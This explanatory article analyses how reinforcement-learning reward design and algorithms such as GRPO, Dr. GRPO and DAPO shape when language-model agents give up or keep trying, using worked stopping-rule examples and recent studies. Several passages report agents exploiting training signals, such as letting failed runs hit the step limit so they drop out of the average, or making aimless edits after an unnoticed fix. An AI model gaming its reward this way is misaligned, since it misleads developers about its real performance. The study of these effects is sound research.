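# How training rewards make learned agents persist too long or quit too early

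## What would it mean for an agent to stop at the right time?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by reward. The program acts, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. An agent is a program that takes a sequence of actions in an environment to complete a task, such as a chess program or a language model that searches the web, edits files and runs code.

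An agent has to decide when to stop as well as what to do. A coding agent that has failed ten times to fix a bug can try again, claim the bug is fixed, or tell the user that it cannot fix it. Agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes continue too long. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found models committing to an answer while their own notes still listed several possible ones. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by the opposite problem, that language models use a great deal of computation on long chains of reasoning that end in a wrong answer. Before blaming training for either habit, we need a standard for when an agent should stop.

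A *run* is everything an agent does on one task from start to end, and it may contain many separate attempts at a solution. Papers also call it a trajectory, rollout or episode. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reward* is the number that the policy is trained to maximize. Often it is an *outcome reward*, given once at the end of the run if a test, a program or another model judges the task done. Some training schemes also subtract a *step cost* for each action, token or tool call.

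A run can end in four ways:

- The agent finishes. It declares the task done and hands in the result, rightly or wrongly.
- The agent abstains. It reports that it cannot do the task or does not know the answer.
- The agent resigns, which is the equivalent in a game: it concedes before the game has played out.
- The environment cuts the run off, usually because the run has reached a step limit.

Only the cut-off is outside the agent's control. The other endings come from its *stopping rule*, the condition under which it ends a run instead of taking another step.

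### The rational rule

A rational agent takes another step only if it expects to gain more from the step than it gives up by taking it. The gain includes whatever the step makes possible later. The standard measure of this is *value*, the reward that an agent following a given policy can expect to collect from the present point on. Time and effort already spent do not affect the decision. An agent that has tried nine times to fix a bug is in the same position as one that has not tried, except for what it has learned about the bug from the nine failures.

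Davidov and colleagues formalize this rule for language models by treating abstention as one more action with its own fixed reward. The agent abstains when the value of continuing drops below that reward. They prove that an agent with this rule, if it knows its values exactly, never does worse on average than the same agent without the option to abstain. When a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and steps carry no penalty, the value of continuing is the probability of eventual success. We assume for now that giving up earns nothing, so the agent compares the value of continuing with zero.

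The mathematics of when to stop goes back to Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), which dealt with tests that do not fix the number of observations in advance. After each observation, the tester accepts a hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that Wald's test for choosing between two simple hypotheses needs the fewest observations on average of all tests with the same error rates.

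Chow and Robbins (1961), in *A Martingale System Theorem and Applications*, moved from tests to rewards in general. In their leading example, a player draws random numbers one at a time, pays for each draw, and on stopping receives the largest number so far. The best rule is to draw again only while the expected improvement on the current maximum exceeds the price of a draw. If the numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.02, the player should stop at the first number that is 0.8 or more.

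A discount can also penalize delay by shrinking the final reward a little with each step. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a small add-on to decide how much reasoning a model should do before it acts, and multiplies the reward by γ for every checkpoint that passes. Waiting for one more checkpoint is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good action by a factor of at least 1/γ. With γ = 0.95, for example, a chance of 0.60 has to rise to about 0.63.

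### A task that may be impossible

For example, an agent might face a task that is solvable with probability 0.6 and otherwise infeasible, meaning that no sequence of permitted actions completes it. The agent doesn't know which kind of task it has. Each attempt at a solvable task succeeds independently with probability 0.2, and the agent can see whether an attempt worked. Success earns a reward of 1, and each attempt carries a penalty of c.

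Every failure is evidence that the task is infeasible. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that the task is solvable after n failures is

q(n) = 0.6 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.6 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.4),

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.2 × q(n). Since success pays 1, that chance is also the expected gain from the attempt, and the agent should compare it with c. For c = 0.05 the figures run as follows. The last column gives the value at each point for an agent that stops at the right time.

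| Failures so far | Belief that the task is solvable | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Chance minus cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.120 | +0.070 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.109 | +0.059 | 0.165 |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.098 | +0.048 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.434 | 0.087 | +0.037 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.381 | 0.076 | +0.026 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.066 | +0.016 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.282 | 0.056 | +0.006 | 0.006 |
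| 7 | 0.239 | 0.048 | −0.002 | 0 |

The seventh attempt is just worth making and the eighth is not, so the agent should give up after seven failures. At that point it still assigns a probability of 0.24 to the task being solvable, so giving up is rational well before the agent is sure that the task is hopeless.

With c = 0.13 the agent should not start, because even the first attempt has only a 0.12 chance of succeeding. With c = 0 it should never give up, because its belief that the task is feasible falls toward zero but never reaches it, so another attempt always has a positive expected gain. On the 40% of tasks that are infeasible, the agent therefore keeps trying forever.

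The example is a special case of the model in *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968). In that model, a searcher looks for an object hidden in one of several boxes, pays for each search, may overlook the object even in the right box, and may quit at any time. An infeasible task corresponds to a box in which every search overlooks the object. Ross requires every search to cost something, and shows that otherwise there may be no best strategy. Suppose that the object is in box 1 with probability 0.1 and in box 2 with probability 0.9, and that finding it pays 10. Searching box 1 is free but finds the object only half the time when it is there. Searching box 2 costs 1 and always finds the object if it is there. An agent that only searches box 1 earns 1 on average. An agent that searches box 1 a few times and then pays to search box 2 earns close to 9.1 on average. Each additional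 free search before the paid one raises that average very slightly, so there is no best time to make the paid search.

### Why looking one step ahead is enough here

The table compares stopping now with making exactly one more attempt. If one more attempt is better than stopping, then stopping is wrong, because at least one plan beats it; Ross proves this for the search problem. The claim that the agent should stop as soon as the next attempt is worse than stopping needs a separate argument, because in general a step that loses on its own may make a later gain possible.

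In the running example, the belief only falls. If the eighth attempt has too small a chance of success to be worth the effort, the ninth has an even smaller chance and takes the same effort, and the same reasoning applies to each attempt after that. Each further attempt would lose more than it gains on average, so any plan to continue would too.

Chow and Robbins called this situation the monotone case. A stopping problem is monotone if, once stopping is better than taking one more step, it stays better whatever happens next. The standard treatment is a 1971 book by Chow, Robbins and David Siegmund. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (Ano, 2026) gives a recent proof that the one-step comparison yields the best possible rule in monotone problems. For a run with a last permitted attempt, the proof in the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* works backward.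 Just before the last attempt, only one step remains, so the one-step comparison is correct. One attempt earlier, if the comparison favors stopping, it will also favor stopping after the next attempt, because the problem is monotone. The agent's best way to continue is therefore to make one more attempt and then stop, which the comparison has already shown to be no better than stopping now. The same argument applies to each earlier attempt. For runs without a last attempt, the chapter adds a condition, which holds when the payoff is a bounded reward minus a total cost that never decreases, as in the running example.

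An agent that looked only one step ahead would quit many real tasks too early. In another of Ross's examples, an object is in box 1 with probability 0.4 or in box 2 with probability 0.6. Each search costs 50, and finding the object earns 100. A search of box 1 never misses, while a search of box 2 finds the object 65% of the time if it is there. No single search is worthwhile, since the better one earns 40 on average and costs 50, and no plan of two searches is worthwhile either. But searching box 1 once and then, if it is empty, box 2 up to twice earns 2.15 on average after costs, because finding box 1 empty shows that the object is in box 2. Similarly, when a coding agent runs a diagnostic, it fixes nothing, but it rules out a cause and makes the next repair more likely to work.

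Even in search problems, working out when to stop can be harder than working out where to look. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a location that the searcher cannot reach and a penalty for stopping without finding the target. The best search order was already known, but the best stopping rule was not, and the paper derives one only under a restriction on the penalty.

### Wrong optimum and failed learning

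Suppose the developer's actual loss from each attempt, in computing time and the user's patience, is 0.05, so the agent should give up after seven failures. After training, the agent makes thirty attempts before it quits. Two different faults could cause this.

The training reward may have left out the cost. With c = 0, giving up after seven failures earns 0.47 on average, and never giving up earns 0.60. The persistent agent is then following the rule that earns more reward, so the training algorithm has worked. In this *wrong optimum*, the policy that earns the most reward is not the one the developer wants.

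Or the reward may have deducted the full 0.05. Giving up after seven failures then earns 0.216, while making up to thirty attempts loses 0.15 on average. The agent is getting less reward than it could. This is *failed learning*, where the policy that maximizes the reward is the right one, but the training process fails to reach it.

To tell failed learning from a reward that favors the wrong stopping rule, one can calculate or measure how much training reward the desired rule would have earned and compare it with what the trained agent earns. The distinction matters because more training or a better algorithm may fix failed learning, but if the reward favors the wrong rule, they bring the agent closer to that rule.

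In the running example, an agent can easily fail to learn exactly when to stop because the average reward changes so little near its peak. Giving up after six failures earns 0.212 on average, after seven 0.216, and after eight 0.215. The eighth attempt loses about 0.002 on average, but each one yields either 0.95 or −0.05, so it takes roughly ten thousand such attempts before the average loss is as large as its sampling error. Stopping one attempt too early or too late hardly matters, but giving up after two failures does, because it earns only 0.122.

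Sin and colleagues provide what looks like a real case. In one of their tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a hidden object and then names a cup. When two cups remain, a guess is right half the time, while lifting one more cup reveals the answer. Their formal objective gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, discounted for elapsed time, so the agent should lift the cup unless the discount is severe. Yet training on the outcome reward, with either of two standard algorithms, left the models less accurate on average than before training. Two of the three benchmarks did not appear in training, so some of the drop may reflect poor transfer to new tasks rather than a failure to learn the training tasks.

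### How training moves the stopping point

Most of the agents in question learn by *policy gradient*. A neural network computes the policy, and the network's behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. After a run, the algorithm works out for each action which small change in the parameters would have made that action more likely. It then makes that change in proportion to how well the run went: forward for a good run, backward for a bad one. In symbols,

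gradient of expected reward = average of (R − b) × gradient of log π(run),

where R is the run's reward, π(run) is the probability that the policy gives to the actions in it, and b is a baseline, a reference level that separates good runs from bad. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain, a baseline that does not depend on the run leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and makes it less noisy.

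*Group-relative training* takes the baseline from other runs on the same task. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the method as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The agent makes a group of runs on one task, often eight, and the algorithm gives each run an *advantage*:

advantage = (the run's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. A run that scores 0.7 therefore counts as good if the others score lower on average, but bad if they score higher.

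Take eight runs on a solvable task from the running example, with c = 0.05. Five succeed at various points and three give up after seven failures. The mean reward is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.58.

| Run | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on attempt 1 | 0.95 | +0.55 | +0.94 |
| Solved on attempt 2 | 0.90 | +0.50 | +0.86 |
| Solved on attempt 3 (two runs) | 0.85 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
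| Solved on attempt 6 | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.51 |
| Gave up after 7 failures (three runs) | −0.35 | −0.75 | −1.28 |

The algorithm applies a run's advantage to every action in it. The three runs that gave up stopped exactly when they should have, but because this task happened to be solvable, the update still makes that decision less likely.

Over many tasks the errors should cancel. Of the runs that have failed seven times, 24% are on solvable tasks, where an eighth attempt brings an average net reward of 0.15. The other 76% are on infeasible tasks, where it loses 0.05. Weighted by frequency, the expected gain from continuing is 0.036 and the expected loss is 0.038, so stopping is better by only 0.002. Anything in the algorithm that treats the two kinds of task unequally can outweigh that difference.

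Dividing by the standard deviation does treat groups of runs unequally. The effect is easiest to see with rewards of 1 and 0 and no step cost. If k of G runs succeed, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which for eight runs is 0.50 when they split evenly and 0.33 when they split seven to one. Bay and Yearick prove that the strength of the whole group's update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division, and to its square without it. The division therefore raises the seven-to-one group's weight from 44% to 66% of the even group's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, correctly warns that the division inflates the advantages in the seven-to-one group, but it overstates the effect when it says the division nearly mutes the even group, which still has more weight.

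The rewards in a unanimous group have a standard deviation of zero, so the group produces no update. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. In the running example without a step cost, every group on an infeasible task is unanimous, since all eight runs earn zero however long they last.

A step cost breaks the tie, and the division then magnifies the difference in reward. Suppose that on an infeasible task four runs quit after six failures and four after eight. Their rewards are −0.30 and −0.40, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for success and failure in an evenly split group. Dividing each push by the standard deviation of its own group changes the push toward continuing from 0.036 to about 0.06, and the push toward quitting from 0.038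 to about 0.76. The exact ratio depends on how much the runs on infeasible tasks differ in length, but the division favors quitting sooner regardless. It can therefore train an agent to give up too early even when the reward has its optimum at seven failures. This counts as failed learning because the fault is in the algorithm, not the reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which restores the original balance, but the remaining signal is still only 0.002 per decision.

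## Why does a reward for success alone give an agent no reason to give up?

Developers often train agents on an outcome reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, with no step cost. Under this reward, giving up is never better than continuing:

1. Giving up earns 0.
2. Continuing cannot earn less than 0, because steps are free and the worst ending also earns 0.
3. If continuing has any chance of success, it earns more than 0 on average.

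In the running example without a step cost, an agent that never stops eventually solves every solvable task. The value of continuing therefore equals the agent's belief that the task is solvable. That belief falls from 0.24 after seven failures to 0.017 after twenty and about 0.00002 after fifty, but it always stays above 0, which is the value of giving up.

Estimating its chance of success more accurately would not give the agent a reason to give up. An agent that correctly puts its chance at one in a million still earns more reward on average by continuing than by stopping. If it correctly puts the chance at zero, it earns the same either way.

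A reward for success alone gives an agent no reason to give up, but it does give one a reason to stop once it has a working solution, because further edits can break it. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting issue and broke the script while correcting it. On one task, an agent that had learned from longer example runs succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts, while one that had learned from shorter examples succeeded in 5 of 8 and took about half as many steps. These agents learned by imitation, so the result shows only that overworking a task can make it fail, which a reward for success would penalize.

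### Why discounting does not supply a reason

Suppose that success on the next attempt pays 0.95, success on the one after that pays 0.95², and so on. The value of continuing after n failures becomes

q(n) × (0.2 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.79 × q(n),

where q(n) is still the belief that the task is solvable. After seven failures this is 0.19 instead of 0.24. A harsher discount would lower it further, but a positive chance of a positive reward stays above zero. Discounting gives the agent a reason to try its best idea first. It gives no reason to quit, because quitting pays 0 whenever it happens.

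A discount starts to matter once quitting earns a reward. If giving up earned 0.1, delay would shrink that reward too, and the agent in this example should quit after 18 failures. Without the discount, there would be no best time to quit because it would always be better to make one more attempt first, as in Ross's example of the free search.

Some developers train agents without a discount. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did so in *T1* for an agent that operates a Linux terminal. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) also left it out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, and they note that any pressure to finish early then has to come from penalties tied to a budget. One agent in their experiments had no such penalty. The prompt showed how much of its budget remained at every turn, but its reward depended on success alone. It used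 about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated, although it adjusted its use to the difficulty of the task.

People often give up on a task because something else is a better use of their time. Training usually scores each run separately, so an agent that quits early gets no credit for the time it frees.

### When persistence is worth the cost

Leaving the cost of attempts out of the reward does less harm when that cost is small compared with the value of success. If each attempt in the running example costs 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the best rule is to give up after 29 failures instead of seven. By then the agent's belief that the task is solvable has fallen to 0.2%. A developer who wants an answer to a hard and valuable problem may reasonably prefer an agent that errs toward persistence.

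Mathematics provides a good example. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, mathematicians who examined the proof thought few people would have followed such a tedious path without an early sign of success. One of them, Jacob Tsimerman, said AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

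Long effort is also more useful when the agent learns from its failures. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system of many agents, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next, and it arrived at the same central approach as OpenAI's model. In research, a failure can raise the chance that the next attempt works, while in the running example it only lowers that chance. When failures do raise it, the agent should keep going for longer than the table in the previous section suggests.

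Persistence uses computing time and can also be risky. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that it gave the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

### Tasks on which every run fails

The way agents learn adds a second problem. A group of runs that all fail produces no update, so training does not favor a run that quit at once over one that repeated the same command a hundred times.

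This happens on very hard tasks as well as infeasible ones. If each run succeeds with probability 0.05, a group of eight contains no success 66% of the time, and at 0.01 the figure is 92%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) calculates that at the worst point of one training run, 85% of the groups produced no update. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops every group whose runs all score the same and fills the gap with new tasks. This keeps the batch full of useful comparisons, but hopeless tasks then have no influence on the agent, even if the training set contains many of them.

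Replacing the group mean with a learned estimate of value does not solve the problem. On a hopeless task, an accurate estimate and the reward are both 0, so the advantage is again 0. Yang and colleagues used a learned estimate and found that, under a reward for complete success, failed runs on overly hard tasks all scored zero even when the agent had met some of the requirements. They switched to rewarding the agent for each test its work passed. This credits partial progress but still gives no reward for recognizing that it cannot complete a task.

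Training on solvable tasks does make the agent less likely to give up. Even without the step cost, the three runs that gave up in the earlier group of eight each get an advantage of −1.29, while the five that succeeded each get +0.77.

Across all runs that have failed seven times, the expected push toward continuing is now 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, and the infeasible tasks add no push toward quitting. With a step cost of 0.05, the push toward continuing was 0.036 and the push toward quitting was 0.038.

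In the running example, the agent cannot tell after seven failures whether its task is solvable, so it does on infeasible tasks whatever it learned to do on solvable ones. Real tasks often look different from each other, so whether a habit carries over depends on how the neural network generalizes. Some evidence suggests that habits spread even to tasks that produce no update. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) examined questions so easy that every answer was correct, which also makes every advantage zero. Answers to these questions still grew longer during training. Words such as "wait" and "however", which often open a new stretch of reasoning, became more common on both easy and hard questions. The paper attributes this to habits the model learned on hard questions.

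The evidence is less direct for hopeless questions. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports that reasoning models often repeat themselves on hard questions until they reach their output limit, even though solvable and unsolvable questions are nearly separable in the models' internal activations before the reasoning starts. This is consistent with the models having relevant information but never having had a reason to act on it, though it does not show that training is the cause. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models write longer answers when a question lacks information needed to solve it, and seldom decline to answer. Models without reasoning training did not show this pattern, but they differ from the reasoning models in more than their reward.

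### Why failed runs can grow longer

GRPO in its original form also favors long failures over short ones, because it divides each run's contribution to the update by the run's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this bias. Suppose two runs fail with an advantage of −1.29, one after 10 actions and the other after 40. Each action in the short run gets a push of −0.129, while each action in the long run gets only −0.032. The update discourages each action in the short failure four times as strongly, so the policy drifts toward longer failures. Among successful runs, the bias favors short ones, because the update reinforces each of their actions more.

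Liu and colleagues list five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm, and found the same division by length in all of them. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions with each algorithm. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the improvement in reward slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and the model's incorrect answers on the test questions were substantially shorter.

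Other experiments support the mechanism. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. In a small test on 100 school mathematics questions, *R²PO* (2026) found that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened incorrect answers from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers stayed at 212.

Liu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from it by reinforcement learning. The average response length changed as follows.

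| Responses | Before training | After training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

This large increase is weak evidence for the bias, which should lengthen failures relative to successes. Here both grew by the same factor. The two sets of incorrect responses also come from different questions, since training fixed most of the earlier errors and the remaining ones were probably on harder questions. The direct comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO is much better evidence.

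The length bias is a failure of learning, because it pulls the agent away from the policy that earns the most reward. Dr. GRPO fixes this bias, but even the policy that earns the most reward never gives up while success is possible.

### Run length before and after training

In several experiments, search agents' runs became shorter when they were trained on success alone, even though this reward gives them no reason to give up. *LiteResearcher* (2026) began with an agent that had learned from example runs and often repeated the same search or revisited the same page. Training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise cut the average run from about 30 turns to 24 and from about 18,000 tokens to 12,000. The share of runs cut off by the length limit fell from 28% to 2%. *KARL* (2026) and *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) also report that search agents' runs became shorter during reinforcement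 learning.

These results are compatible with the argument that a reward for success alone gives an agent no reason to give up. The runs in *LiteResearcher* had a maximum length, so each repeated search took up room that a better search could have used. Dropping the repetition made success more likely and so raised the expected reward. The developers had also removed every task on which all eight trial runs failed, so the agent had little chance to learn what to do when nothing works.

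Other experiments point toward more persistence. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) trained agents to operate a phone and found that GRPO with a single reward at the end led to repetitive loops on the longest tasks. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced an agent's task with a new one and measured how much it kept choosing actions suited to the old task. Ordinary reinforcement learning increased this tendency in all three environments tested. Yang and colleagues saw runaway growth in the number of turns in experiments with a smaller model, but the reward in those experiments depended on how many tests passed, which may itself encourage longer runs.

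None of these experiments measures how often an agent gives up on tasks known to be infeasible, before and after training with a reward for success alone. There is therefore little evidence that such training makes agents persist at tasks they can't complete.

In the most controlled test, reported in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle in which a familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually works. Sometimes the chest has changed and only another tool opens it. A failed key might just have jammed, so the agent has to decide when to stop trying it. For a chest that changes 5% of the time, the best policy is to switch after two failures. Before reinforcement learning, the models' probability of switching was 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Afterward, it was 10% and 77%.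 Training on success had moved the models closer to the best policy, making them more likely to retry after one failure and to switch after two.

The result changed when switching was rare in the original training data. If the data showed a switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. The models' already small probability of switching fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key kept earning rewards. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, since the models had more chances to try it and win. More training cannot help an agent discover giving up in this way, because giving up never earns a reward when only success is rewarded.

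## What does a fixed step limit teach an agent?

An agent that loses no reward for taking extra steps has no reason to quit, so developers usually end its runs with a step limit, such as 50 turns or 32,000 tokens. What the agent learns from the limit depends on how training treats the runs that reach it, and on whether the agent later works under the same limit.

### Running out of time is not the same as finishing

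No further reward can follow checkmate in a chess game, but a walking robot that the training program resets after 1,000 steps could have kept walking. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues pointed out that developers commonly treated these two kinds of ending as the same, and they analyzed the problems this causes.

Many algorithms learn value estimates one step at a time. They move the estimate for the current situation toward a target:

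target = reward for this step + γ × estimated value of the next situation,

where γ is the discount. If the task has ended, the second term drops out. Suppose that the next situation is worth 0.8, that this step earns no reward, that there is no discount, and that a time limit happens to end a quarter of the runs at this point. An algorithm that treats the time limit as a real ending gets a target of 0.8 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, so its estimate settles at 0.6. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the right answer is 0.8. If the limit is part of the task, the right answer is about 0.8 for an agent with plenty of time left and 0 for an agent with none. The estimate of 0.6 is wrong in every case.

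Pardo and colleagues propose a different remedy for each kind of limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input, so that it can learn different values for different amounts of time. If the limit is only a convenience, the algorithm should still include an estimate of the reward that would have followed the cut-off, which is called bootstrapping.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" tested both remedies on a small grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1 point, standing still had no penalty, and a run lasted three steps. The standard agent always set off for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. The agent that received the remaining time as an input stood still in those cases. The agent with bootstrapping headed for the goal worth 50, the best choice when time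 is unlimited.

The choice of remedy also changes what an agent does near the end of a run. In a simulation of a one-legged robot, the agent given the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, because the fall that followed came too late to reduce its reward. The agent trained with bootstrapping learned to hop for at least a million steps, even though its training runs lasted only a few hundred.

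Group-relative training uses the rewards of complete runs and learns no value estimates, so it avoids this error. The agent may still need to know how much time is left. If the limit never changes, the agent can work this out by counting the steps it has taken, which a language model can often do from the record of its own run.

### Unused steps are worth nothing

Even an agent that knows exactly how much time it has left gains nothing by stopping early. In the running example without a step cost, an agent with m attempts left after n failures will still succeed with probability

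q(n) × (1 − 0.8ᵐ),

which is above zero whenever m is at least 1, so the agent should use every attempt. With a limit of 7 attempts it solves 47% of tasks, and with a limit of 30 it solves 60%. On the 40% of tasks that are infeasible, it always runs into the limit.

A developer who knows that the agent should stop after seven failures can set the limit to seven. But one limit rarely suits every task. Suppose that on some other tasks, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2 if the task is solvable. Each failure is then stronger evidence that the task can't be solved, and with a penalty of 0.05 per attempt, the agent should give up after four. With a limit of seven, it makes up to three attempts too many.

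A step limit discourages waste when steps are scarce, because a wasted step may be the one the agent needed. A generous limit has almost no such effect. Suppose training could raise the success rate of each attempt on a solvable task from 0.20 to 0.25. With a limit of two attempts, the agent's chance of solving the task would rise from 36% to 44%. With a limit of 30, it would rise from 99.9% to almost 100%. An agent trained under a generous limit therefore gains almost no reward from improving each attempt, as long as it keeps trying.

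A hidden, random limit doesn't give the agent a reason to quit either. If every step has the same chance h of being the last, the limit has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − h per step, and discounting alone gives the agent no reason to quit.

### Scoring cut-off runs zero or dropping them

When a run reaches the limit, the developer can score it as a failure or leave it out of the update. The main argument for leaving it out, from *DAPO* (2025), is that punishing a run only for its length can penalize sound reasoning that needed to run longer. DAPO's "overlong filtering" therefore removes cut-off runs from the loss, the quantity that the update reduces. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) adds that penalizing sound but unfinished reasoning is especially common early in training.

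Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extends the idea to a coding agent trained with outcome rewards and calls it "compact filtering". The filter drops every run that fills the model's context, takes more than 20 minutes or reaches the maximum number of steps. The main reason, almost the reverse of DAPO's, is that a coding agent may fix a bug in its first ten steps without noticing and then edit random files until the limit. If the tests still pass, the run earns a reward of 1, and training reinforces the aimless editing along with the fix. Together AI wanted to reward the agent only when it deliberately submitted its work, which should encourage it to test the work first. In a comparison on a smaller model, filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

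Neither argument covers an agent that might give up. Suppose that, of eight runs on a solvable task from the running example, three succeed, two give up, and three hit the limit without success. The advantages then depend on how the algorithm handles the three runs that hit the limit.

| Outcome | Cut-off runs score zero | Dropped before computing the group mean | Dropped after computing the group mean |
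|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded (three runs) | +1.29 | +0.82 | +1.29 |
| Gave up (two runs) | −0.77 | −1.22 | −0.77 |
| Cut off (three runs) | −0.77 | no update | no update |

If runs cut off at the step limit score zero, training discourages reaching the limit as much as giving up or submitting a wrong answer. If the algorithm leaves these runs out of training, it discourages only giving up and submitting a wrong answer. An agent that doubts its work then does better to keep going until the limit than to submit.

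Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, proved a general version of this result for PPO, which takes its baseline from a second network, the critic. If cut-off runs are missing from the training of both networks and the critic is accurate, the algorithm maximizes

average reward among finished runs = (total probability-weighted reward of finished runs) / (probability of finishing).

An agent can raise its average reward among finished runs by succeeding more often, or by letting its failures run past the limit so that they no longer count. In the running example with a limit of ten attempts, giving up after seven failures earns 0.47 on average. Never giving up solves 54% of tasks, but every finished run is a success, so the average among finished runs is 1, as it would be even if the agent solved only 1% of tasks.

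*EasyPPO* came close to this extreme. Zhou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. When they dropped cut-off runs from the updates of both the policy and the critic, the reward among finished runs rose, but the share of runs that hit the limit approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Keeping all runs in both updates made the reward collapse repeatedly. Their best option was to drop cut-off runs from the policy's update but keep them in the critic's, though the share of cut-off runs still jumped once late in training. This resembles the last column of the table, because the cut-off runs lower the baseline and so give finished runs a net positive push. Removing cut-off runs only from the loss, as DAPO and Together AI describe, probably works similarly, but it still scores giving up worse than running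 out of time.

Dropping cut-off runs made answers longer in other experiments too. In *VL Norm* (2025), this method, called overlong filtering, produced the longest answers of the methods compared, while a penalty that grew as the answer neared the limit produced the shortest. The effect on accuracy is less clear. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), dropping cut-off runs helped when the limit was short, made almost no difference at 24,000 tokens, and hurt at 32,000. This makes sense if a short limit mostly cuts off sound reasoning and a long one mostly cuts off rambling. But *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) favored penalizing cut-off runs even with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which initially cut off about 40% of answers. The penalty reduced the model's token use without hurting its later improvement under longer limits.

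Tests of trained agents usually count cut-off runs as failures. Epoch AI notes that a coding benchmark, also called DeepSWE, fails runs that time out or fill the context window. An agent that learned only from runs that finished was therefore trained for a different goal from the one these tests measure.

### What happens when the limit gets tighter

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents trained under a generous turn limit cope with a tighter one. They used four benchmarks: FrozenLake (crossing a grid to a goal, up to 70 turns), DeepCoder-MT (writing and revising programs, 10 turns), BFCL (calling software tools, 24 turns) and InterCode-SQL (querying databases, 10 turns). The prompt always stated the limit and the number of turns left.

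The table gives results for a model with 4 billion parameters trained with GRPO. Each figure is the percentage of tasks on which at least one of eight runs succeeded. "Fixed" means training with the full limit only, and "varied" means training with BudgetMix, a remedy described below.

| Benchmark | Quarter limit: before training | Quarter limit: fixed | Quarter limit: varied | Full limit: before training | Full limit: fixed | Full limit: varied |
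|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
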